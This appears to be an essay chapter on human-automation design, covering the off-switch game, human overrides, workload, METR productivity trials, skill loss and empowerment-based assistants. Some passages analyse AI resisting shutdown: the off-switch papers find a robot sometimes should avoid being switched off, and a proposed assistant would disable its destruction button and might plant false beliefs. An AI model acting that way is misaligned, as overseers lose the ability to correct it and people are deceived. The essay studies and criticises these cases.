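*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question of who should prevail as a small mathematical game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain whether a particular action would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to both.

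Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A human who always recognizes a bad action would stop it and allow the good ones, so waiting for the human's decision would be worth 0.8 on average. A robot with this goal therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

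Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this result in general. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit depends on the human's choice being related to the value of the action, so the robot would have no reason to wait for a lightning strike that might switch it off regardless of whether the action was good or bad.

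Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then:

- a good action goes ahead with probability 0.8 × (1 − *e*) and adds 1
- a bad action goes ahead with probability 0.2 × *e* and costs 2
- waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e*, or 0.8 − 1.2*e*.

This is more than 0.4 only while *e* is below one third.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
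|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 33.3% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The limit on human error depends on how likely the machine's action is to be good and how large the loss from a bad action could be. If the action is good with probability 0.95, waiting for the human helps only if the human errs less than about 10 percent of the time. If the loss from a bad action is 10 instead of 2, at the same probability, the limit rises to about 34 percent. A supervisor therefore has to be more accurate to improve on a more reliable machine, but even a fairly poor one helps when the possible loss is large enough.

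The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. If the human in the original example stops a share *f* of good actions and allows a share *g* of bad ones, waiting is better only if 2*f* + *g* is less than 1. A nervous supervisor who stops half of the good actions adds nothing, even if no bad action gets through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people are most likely to be wrong when little is at stake. In their example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not recognize a problem with the driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot holds, because the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. In that general case, the robot's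 best choice depends on only five statistics.

### What the calculation leaves out

If the delay from waiting for the human lowers the expected value by 0.1, waiting is worthwhile only if the human's error rate is below 25 percent. If the delay lowers it by 0.4, waiting has no net benefit even if the human never errs. Close to V1, the loss from delay is likely to outweigh everything else.

The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) added this to the model and found that a robot whose goal is to serve the human's interests should sometimes avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational human. The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position to the human in this model, since he gave an order without seeing what the collision avoidance systems had advised.

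The machine may misestimate the probability that its action is good, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to do this calculation itself. Suppose the human errs 35 percent of the time. A machine that estimates a 0.8 probability that its action is good will value waiting at 0.38 and acting at 0.40, so it acts. If the true probability is only 0.5, acting is worth −0.50 and waiting −0.025, so the machine has bypassed the human when its own estimate was wrong.

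MCAS made no such calculation, but it had a similar weakness. It treated one sensor's reading as true and did not count anything the pilots did as evidence that the sensor had failed. Their more than 20 attempts to raise the nose would have been strong evidence. Designers should therefore use test results to set the limits of a machine's authority, and not let the machine's confidence in a particular case decide whether anyone can stop it.

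The calculation also leaves out accountability. It measures only outcomes, but a person facing jail may be entitled to a decision from a judge who can hear objections and give reasons. Someone could reasonably accept a somewhat higher error rate for that. This is a better reason for human authority than Billings's, because it rests on the rights of those affected and applies even if the operator would gladly give up the responsibility.

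### How good human overrides are

Bail decisions provide field evidence on how well people use the final say. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit an offense if released, and the judge can overrule its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so it uses differences between judges who received similar cases.

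They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired after that stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

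Both studies measure success narrowly. A manager may want friendly workers as well as ones who stay, and a judge may care about the effect of detention on a defendant's children. But the results are hard to reconcile with a general assumption that the human should have the final say because people have better judgment. They are also evidence against taking the final say away from everyone, since one judge in ten used it well.

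A court could give judges regular reports on how their overrides turn out, and ask them to record what they knew that was not in the algorithm's data. That might help more judges use their authority to override well. Taking that authority away from the less accurate judges would be more direct, but it would raise the question of whether someone should be jailed on an algorithm's decision alone.

### Microsoft's draft code

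Microsoft has proposed a stricter rule for its own AI models. Its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published for consultation in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

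This ranking differs from the off-switch game, in which the robot resists if it expects the human to do enough harm. Under Microsoft's rule, a model would accept shutdown even when it calculated that the person was making a mistake. That is a sensible precaution against a model whose estimates are wrong. It also does little harm in much office work, where an unfinished report can wait until morning.

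Giving a human the final say is riskier when stopping the model can do harm. Stopping a model halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors with neither the old set nor the new one. The model's designers can reduce this danger by making each step reversible and defining a safe state in which to stop. A model controlling an aircraft just above the runway would need a different arrangement, because it could not reach a safe state within a second or two.

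A ranking also doesn't guarantee that people will use their control well. An employee can shut down a model only after noticing that something is wrong, and may have to choose between waiting for an explanation and stopping useful work. The draft was not yet part of any model's training when Microsoft published it, so its effect on models' behavior had not yet been tested.

### When the person should prevail

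The operator should have the final say on a task if the operator's decisions do less harm than the machine's when the two disagree. Designers have to measure this with the people who will do the job, given the information and time they will actually have. The measurement has to include harm from delay and from stopping an action that should have gone ahead.

For the human's authority to work in practice, operators need to know that the automation is acting and be able to overrule it with a simple action that works even in the worst conditions they may face. A separate rule should determine what happens if they do not respond. If the machine gets the final say, the company that gave it this authority should take responsibility for the result.

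There will be no measurements for failures that nobody has foreseen. A reasonable default is to let the person overrule the machine if they have a separate source of information and time to use it, because the machine may be relying on a broken sensor. If one person's mistake or malice could kill many others, a second person should have to agree before anyone can switch off a protection.

Hospitals divide authority in a similar way with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. Many pumps have a soft dose limit that a nurse can override and a hard limit that the nurse can't. A hospital could have pharmacists review 500 overrides without knowing who made them. If they judged 460 correct and found that the 40 mistakes caused serious harm only at more than twice the soft limit, the hospital could leave smaller overrides to one nurse, require a second nurse's agreement for larger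 ones, and set the hard limit above any dose a patient could need. It would also have to measure how long a second nurse takes to arrive on a night shift, because a patient in shock may not be able to wait five minutes for approval.

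## Making the operator's work easier and more satisfying

Requiring a second nurse to approve a large dose may protect the patient, but it makes the work harder for both nurses. Sheridan's list includes making the operator's job easier, more enjoyable or more satisfying, but he accepted this only if the system performs no worse.

### Three aims and one condition

The principle combines three aims that can conflict: demanding less of the operator's attention or strength, making the work more enjoyable at the time, and making it work that the operator finds worthwhile on reflection. A surgeon may finish a ten-hour operation exhausted, having enjoyed little of it, and still consider it worthwhile. A guard who watches films beside a quiet alarm panel has an easy and pleasant night, but may think the job pointless. A designer who asks operators only whether they like a new system will not learn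 which of the three has changed.

Sheridan's condition is more lenient than some official rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance, and recommends that the automated task be less difficult than the manual task it replaces. A tool that reduces operators' eye strain but leaves speed and accuracy unchanged would meet Sheridan's condition but not the FAA's. Sheridan's condition seems better, since reducing strain on operators is a good reason to automate even if nobody else benefits.

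But his condition doesn't specify which performance counts or for how long. A tool can help on an ordinary day and do harm in an emergency, or help this year and weaken operators' skills by next year.

### Too little work, or work at the wrong time

Designers often introduce automation to reduce workload, which helps only if the workload was too high. The American standard advises against both extremely high and extremely low workload. Its example of a harmful reduction is an autopilot that takes over in cruise, when the pilots already have little to do.

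One explanation for the harm is that people with nothing to do get bored and think about something else. The psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested another in 2002, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task. Under either explanation, people would respond slowly to a sudden problem, but the remedies differ. A loud alarm might be enough for someone who is daydreaming, but someone whose capacity has shrunk would also need time to recover it, so the alarm would have to come earlier.

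Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work in quiet periods and add work in busy ones. A flight computer can do this if it handles hours of level flight but needs new instructions when a controller changes the runway shortly before landing. The pilots then have to type when they should be watching the runway and other traffic.

A lower average workload can hide an overload at the busiest time. Suppose a crew has 10 minutes of work in each of five hours of cruise, and 15 minutes of work in the last 20 minutes of the flight. A new computer halves the work in cruise but adds 6 minutes at the end. Total work falls from 65 minutes to 46, but the crew now has 21 minutes of work to do in the last 20 minutes.

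| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work during five hours of cruise | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Work during the last 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Total | 65 minutes | 46 minutes |

The total work falls by 29 percent, and the pilots might well report an easier flight. But they now have 21 minutes of work to do in 20 minutes, so they will have to rush or skip something just before landing. A designer should measure workload in the busiest few minutes as well as over the whole flight.

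Automation could ease peaks in workload by detecting when an operator is overloaded and taking over some of the work. Sheridan pointed out that this requires a quick and reliable measure of workload, which is hard to obtain. Lee and Seppelt, like Bainbridge, warn in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that reducing human involvement often disappoints designers.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* with 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for nearly all of them whether AI was allowed. Most programmers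 who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the various estimates come to:

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
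| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured result has a 95 percent confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The programmers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave a similar result.

The recordings also showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and one programmer spent at least an hour on an attempt that he then threw away.

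Even so, 69 percent of the participants kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues considered whether people were trading speed for ease. One programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. The researchers doubted that so many had kept the tool only because they wrongly believed it made them faster. Cursor may have made the work easier or more pleasant, but the trial did not measure either systematically.

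This complicates Sheridan's advice that researchers observe what people do all day instead of relying on what they say they like. An observer who saw most of these programmers keep using the tool would have learned that they preferred it, but could easily have concluded that it made them faster.

The trial's main weakness is its narrow setting. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They knew things about the code that nobody had written down, so the AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer. More than half had never used Cursor. The trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has become far better at programming since then.

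### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

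METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

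Holding back even a few such tasks can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 percent. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks that were previously not worth the time, such as making a polished dashboard that a project hardly needs.

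The reported gains may be exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

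Newer evidence suggests that AI now helps more than it did. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI, so the result does not show how either would compare with people working without it.

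METR also estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company's pace also depends on much more than how quickly each programmer finishes a task.

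The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what today's tools do. The gap between programmers' perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss. When METR published its survey in May 2026, its own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared the two for the same people and the same measure. With newer tools, programmers may be right that they work faster, yet still be no better at judging their own speed.

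Which output an employer counts also matters. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research from 2026 in which programmers using AI wrote much more code, without a proportionate increase in the software they released. A manager who counts lines of code could conclude that the job had become more productive as well as easier, while customers saw little difference.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

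An operator who performs well with a tool can become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial plants. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this from Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after the clinics began using it. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later examinations.

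The main weakness is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have become busier. A stronger study would also follow similar clinics without AI over the same months. If detection rates fell there too, skill loss would be a less likely explanation.

In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then tested them without AI. Those who had used the assistant understood the library less well on average and had not been clearly faster. People who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

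The experiment covered one short session with a test straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work. It also concerns a different problem from the Polish study. An experienced doctor who loses some skill may recover it with practice, but a beginner who never acquired the skill needs training before relying on the tool.

Skill loss can also make a tool look better than it is. Becker and colleagues noted that programmers who use AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes both with and without AI. After a year, the programmer still needs 100 minutes with AI but 125 without. In a new trial, AI would appear to cut the time by 20 percent, although the programmer is no faster than before. To detect the skill loss, researchers have to compare each person's unaided performance over time.

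Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and hardly any need to. A skill is worth keeping if people need it when the automation fails, or to judge whether the automation is right. The American standard requires that a system not rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has weakened, that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency. A designer can apply this by listing the tasks operators would have to do without the automation and testing operators on them.

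### Alienation and worthwhile work

Automation can harm workers even when it performs perfectly, so performance, the test used so far, is not enough to judge whether an easier job is acceptable. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a reprint of an essay from the 1980s, describes several ways remotely supervised robots could alienate their operators. Operators no longer touch the product, and may lose skills that were part of their identity. They may be anxious because they don't understand what the machine will do next. They may feel inferior to it, or enslaved by it, and stop taking responsibility for what it does.

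Elsewhere, Sheridan added the loss of contact with other people, more central control by management, and actual or threatened unemployment. These problems need different remedies. A clearer display might help an operator who is mystified by the machine but will not help one who is about to lose the job. Sheridan thought that education and a say in whether to introduce such machines and how to use them would serve operators best.

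Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, argue that research on automation focuses too much on performance. They cite five features of meaningful work: purpose, social relationships, the use and development of skills, recognition, and autonomy. Automation can remove some of these while reducing effort. In a study they describe, people who enjoyed driving felt supported by cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead, but found driving less meaningful with it.

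Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's other example is an author whose typewriter writes the text by itself. The author can still edit the result, but "editing is not writing", so the job has changed. Some authors might like it better. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also quote the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who said she would not want to fix her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface. Whether delegating a task makes work less worthwhile therefore depends on what the task means to the person. They mainly argue for a research program rather than report results, and they accept that much of the subject remains unexplored.

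If worthwhile work matters in itself, Sheridan's condition is too strict, because it would rule out even a small loss of output, however much the worker gained. Sheridan seems to have had doubts too, since in the reprinted essay he called productivity a noble criterion only if it includes workers' sense of fulfillment as well as output. On that definition, a workshop that makes slightly fewer chairs could be more productive if its carpenters find the work much more fulfilling.

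The best objection concerns who bears the loss. If the carpenters own the workshop, they can decide to earn a little less in return for more satisfying work. A doctor cannot fairly make the same choice if it means missing cancers, because the patients are the ones harmed. Employers and customers are in between, since they can agree to a higher cost or a longer wait, but someone has to tell them about it.

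The people making the trade also have to know what they are giving up. Programmers who volunteer on open-source projects could reasonably accept a task that takes 19 percent longer if it is much less tiring. Those in the 2025 trial didn't make that choice, because they believed they were working faster. In METR's later survey, the median participant said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That suggests people value the tools highly, but the question was hypothetical and METR considered the evidence weak.

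Some apparent losses also disappear over a longer period. Suppose a workshop of 20 people replaces six of them each year, and each newcomer produces half the normal output for the first three months. If more satisfying work reduced departures to two a year, the workshop would gain six person-months of work, or 2.5 percent of its annual output. It could then work 2 percent more slowly and still make slightly more chairs over the year than before.

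### Setting a floor and checking skill

To be usable, the principle must state the aim, a minimum level of performance, and when to test the operators' skill without the automation. The minimum should apply during the busiest periods and emergencies as well as on an average day. It can be below the present level only if the people who would be worse off have agreed to it. Operators' opinions are good evidence of whether the work has become more pleasant or worthwhile, but someone else should measure performance.

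For example, a clinic could adopt AI for colonoscopy to reduce doctors' eye strain. It could require them to find growths in at least as large a share of patients as before, and check every six months that they can still do so without AI. The check would need many patients, because if a doctor normally finds growths in 30 percent of them, chance alone could move the result of 100 examinations by about 9 percentage points either way. With 1,000 examinations at each check, the clinic as a whole could detect a fall of about 4 points.

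Turning off a helpful system for 1,000 patients could cause harm. The clinic could instead show every doctor the same recorded examinations, with known growths, and compare their scores with those from before it introduced the AI. Recordings do not test how well a doctor moves the camera, so the clinic would still need some supervised practice without AI. If scores fell, it could schedule more practice without AI and test again after three months.

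The carpenters could choose different terms. They might aim for more worthwhile work, accept up to 5 percent fewer chairs a year, and review the sales figures before voting again after twelve months. They would need to test their hand skills only if the workshop had to keep producing when its machines broke down.

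## Empowering the operator

The carpenters in that workshop can vote on how they use their machines, a kind of power that doesn't come from any machine. Sheridan's list includes empowering the operator as far as possible. The Aerospace Corporation's version would do this through a flexible interface and automation itself. Sheridan objected that the operator may feel a false sense of empowerment. For example, an office worker may feel better after turning down a thermostat that isn't connected to the heating, but the room stays just as warm.

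### Four things called empowerment

People use the word for at least four different gains. Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an app for requesting shifts:

| Gain | In the shift app | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| More options on the interface | Nurses can choose among 20 kinds of request instead of 5 | Count the choices |
| More real effect on outcomes | Requests change the roster more often | Compare what nurses asked for with what they got |
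| More ability that lasts | Nurses become better at drawing up a safe roster themselves | Test them with the app switched off |
| More standing in the organization | Nurses vote on the rules for sharing out night shifts | See whose view prevails when nurses and managers disagree about the rules |

Each of these gains can grow without the others. If a manager ignores the requests and writes the roster as before, the 15 new kinds of request give nurses more options but no more influence over the roster. An app that grants most requests does give nurses influence, even if those who rely on it lose the skill of balancing a ward. A nurse who can override a single shift may still have no say in the rules. Sheridan's warning is most relevant when a designer adds options and assumes the other gains will follow.

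### A measure in bits

Researchers on artificial life have defined the second of these gains mathematically. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to measure how much control an animal or robot has without specifying what it wants. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which an action is the message sent and its later effect on the senses is the message received. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

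E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that S′ provides about A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so the measure concerns what the agent could do. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, the agent need not take any of these actions.

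If every button works reliably, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes:

| Control panel | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four buttons with four distinct outcomes | 2 bits |
| The same four buttons after automation merges the outcomes into two | 1 bit |
| Four more buttons, but still only two outcomes | 1 bit |
| Two outcomes, with each button producing the wrong one 10 percent of the time | 0.53 bits |
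| Any number of buttons, none of them connected | 0 bits |

The panel with eight buttons gives the operator half as many bits as the original, though it seems to offer more choices. Klyubin and colleagues reasoned that actions with the same effect may count as one.

However, the answer depends on which effects count. Suppose each of the eight buttons lights its own lamp. If the lamps count as outcomes, the panel scores 3 bits, and the measure reproduces the false sense of empowerment it seemed to expose. Klyubin and colleagues recognized this difficulty in an example about turning a page. Turning it with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page matters, but the results differ if the feeling in each hand matters too.

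In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism, so it counts only what the agent can perceive. This suits an animal that learns from its senses, but it can mislead a plant designer. An operator who opens a valve and gets no reading has zero empowerment over the tank, even though the tank is draining. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a more selective version that counts only the parts of the future the agent wants to control, which means someone has to decide which parts those are.

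### Assistants that don't know the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and can do harm if it guesses wrong. Some researchers have instead trained assistants to increase the person's empowerment, so that the person can reach whatever goal they have.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, first tried this on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when it had only two candidates and one was right. When any square could be the goal, it succeeded half the time. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clue. The assistant that increased empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant when it had two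 candidates.

They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft in a video game that most players find very hard. A copilot program could change the players' commands but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot, and 33 percent with one whose training also rewarded empowerment. True empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

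Players also rated their own control higher on average, at 4.7 out of 7 instead of 3.6, but that difference could be due to chance after allowing for the number of questions in the survey. The evidence for a real effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for a feeling of control, which is the reverse of Sheridan's worry. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

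People often want things that reduce their options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places. Nobody would want an assistant to stop the family from having the child. The paper proves that increasing a version of empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is not true of families or of pilots who want to land.

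This version measures the influence people have when they act as they normally do, rather than the most they could have, which makes it easier to estimate in complicated settings. In a cooking game with a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant using this measure, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one using the 2020 method. No real people took part in the tests.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train it, they took existing programs and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest stretch of text whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, which was about 6 percent for the version they tested on people. At that threshold,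 if each fragment has a 90 percent probability, the assistant learns to write 26 fragments before it stops. If the third fragment instead has only a 3 percent probability because many choices are plausible there, it learns to stop after two.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of up to 20 fragments. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained version more.

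| Average per programmer | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

With the trained assistant, a typical programmer had to dismiss about 190 unwanted suggestions instead of about 310. That is a real improvement in comfort, but these measures do not show whether people solved more problems or became better programmers. All the tasks were programming-contest problems, which have much clearer goals than most software projects.

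### Options that lead nowhere

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how badly the measure can go wrong. They imagine a person with four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant that can offer one of two interfaces.

- One interface has seven switches that affect none of the goals. At each move the person can flip a switch or leave them all alone, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits.
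- The other interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none at all. That allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer the operator useless switches. In randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, ranking situations by empowerment and by goal attainment gave roughly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The measure therefore fails worst where the operator can adjust many irrelevant things, as in much office software.

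Measuring information can also hide a wrong result. In another of their examples, an interface has two possible results and gives people the one they want 90 percent of the time. If someone swaps the two results, the outcome still reveals just as much about what the person was trying to do, but the person usually gets the wrong one unless they discover the swap.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring power by the goals people can attain. For every goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it, allowing for human mistakes. They apply an exponent to each probability (they suggest 2), add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm.

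On this measure, a person who can reliably obtain any of four results has 2 bits of power. Suppose a designer adds four more results, but the longer menu is so confusing that the person gets the one they want only 60 percent of the time. The sum is then 8 × 0.36 = 2.88, which gives 1.5 bits. Unlike the extra buttons on the control panel, the four new results are real, but adding them leaves the person with less power.

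An assistant can use the same approach to decide when to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces the result's value by 1 percent. By their formula, asking once for confirmation raises the person's chance of getting what they want, adjusted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

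The proposed assistant would also behave in some alarming ways. It would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped people reach their goals. These predictions are theoretical, but they are a good reason not to make human power, however well measured, an assistant's only aim.

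### Ana's weekends and Ben's

A hospital roster has a limited number of free weekends. Suppose a nurse, Ana, has an AI assistant that claims attractive shift swaps within seconds, while her colleague Ben checks the app after work. Ana can soon choose among eight rosters, and Ben has to take the one that is left, even though nobody designed the assistant to harm him.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use the term "bystander disempowerment" for when an assistant reduces one person's influence while helping another. They generated 400 small grids in which a user and a bystander each tried to reach changing goals while an assistant moved boxes to help only the user. They tested whether the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

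| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence when the assistant increased the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The highest figure comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal rather than those that increased empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. In other grids, the assistant occupied the square the bystander wanted.

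Sometimes the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant acting at random might have freed the bystander by accidentally moving the box, but with no assistant the bystander would have been just as stuck. The percentages also measure only how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

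Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals with the new assistant.

A sum can still favor the person who already has more. If Ana can choose among eight rosters and Ben has one, they have 3 bits and 0 bits, for a total of 3. If each can choose between two rosters, the total is 2. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to whoever has least. At one setting, the unequal arrangement scores −0.17 and the equal one scores 0, and the unequal score stays below zero however many rosters Ana gets. The formula protects Ben but doesn't account for need. If Ana cares for a sick parent at weekends and Ben would happily work them, an equal split would be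 worse for both.

None of these totals includes the patients. They need enough skilled nurses on every shift more than they need options of their own, so the hospital should not compromise safe staffing to give nurses more choices.

The employer may gain the most power, for instance if the app shows managers which nurses keep refusing night shifts. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviews 39 papers on adapting factory work to the people who do it. Sensors can estimate workers' fatigue and strain, but the results rarely change the work as it happens. One platform combines workers' physiological data with production figures for managers to analyze afterwards. Workers almost never help decide how their tasks are adapted. The review excludes unpublished commercial systems, some of which may do better. Even so, a factory could install such sensors in the name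 of human-centered work and leave its workers with less power than before.

### Letting an assistant decide

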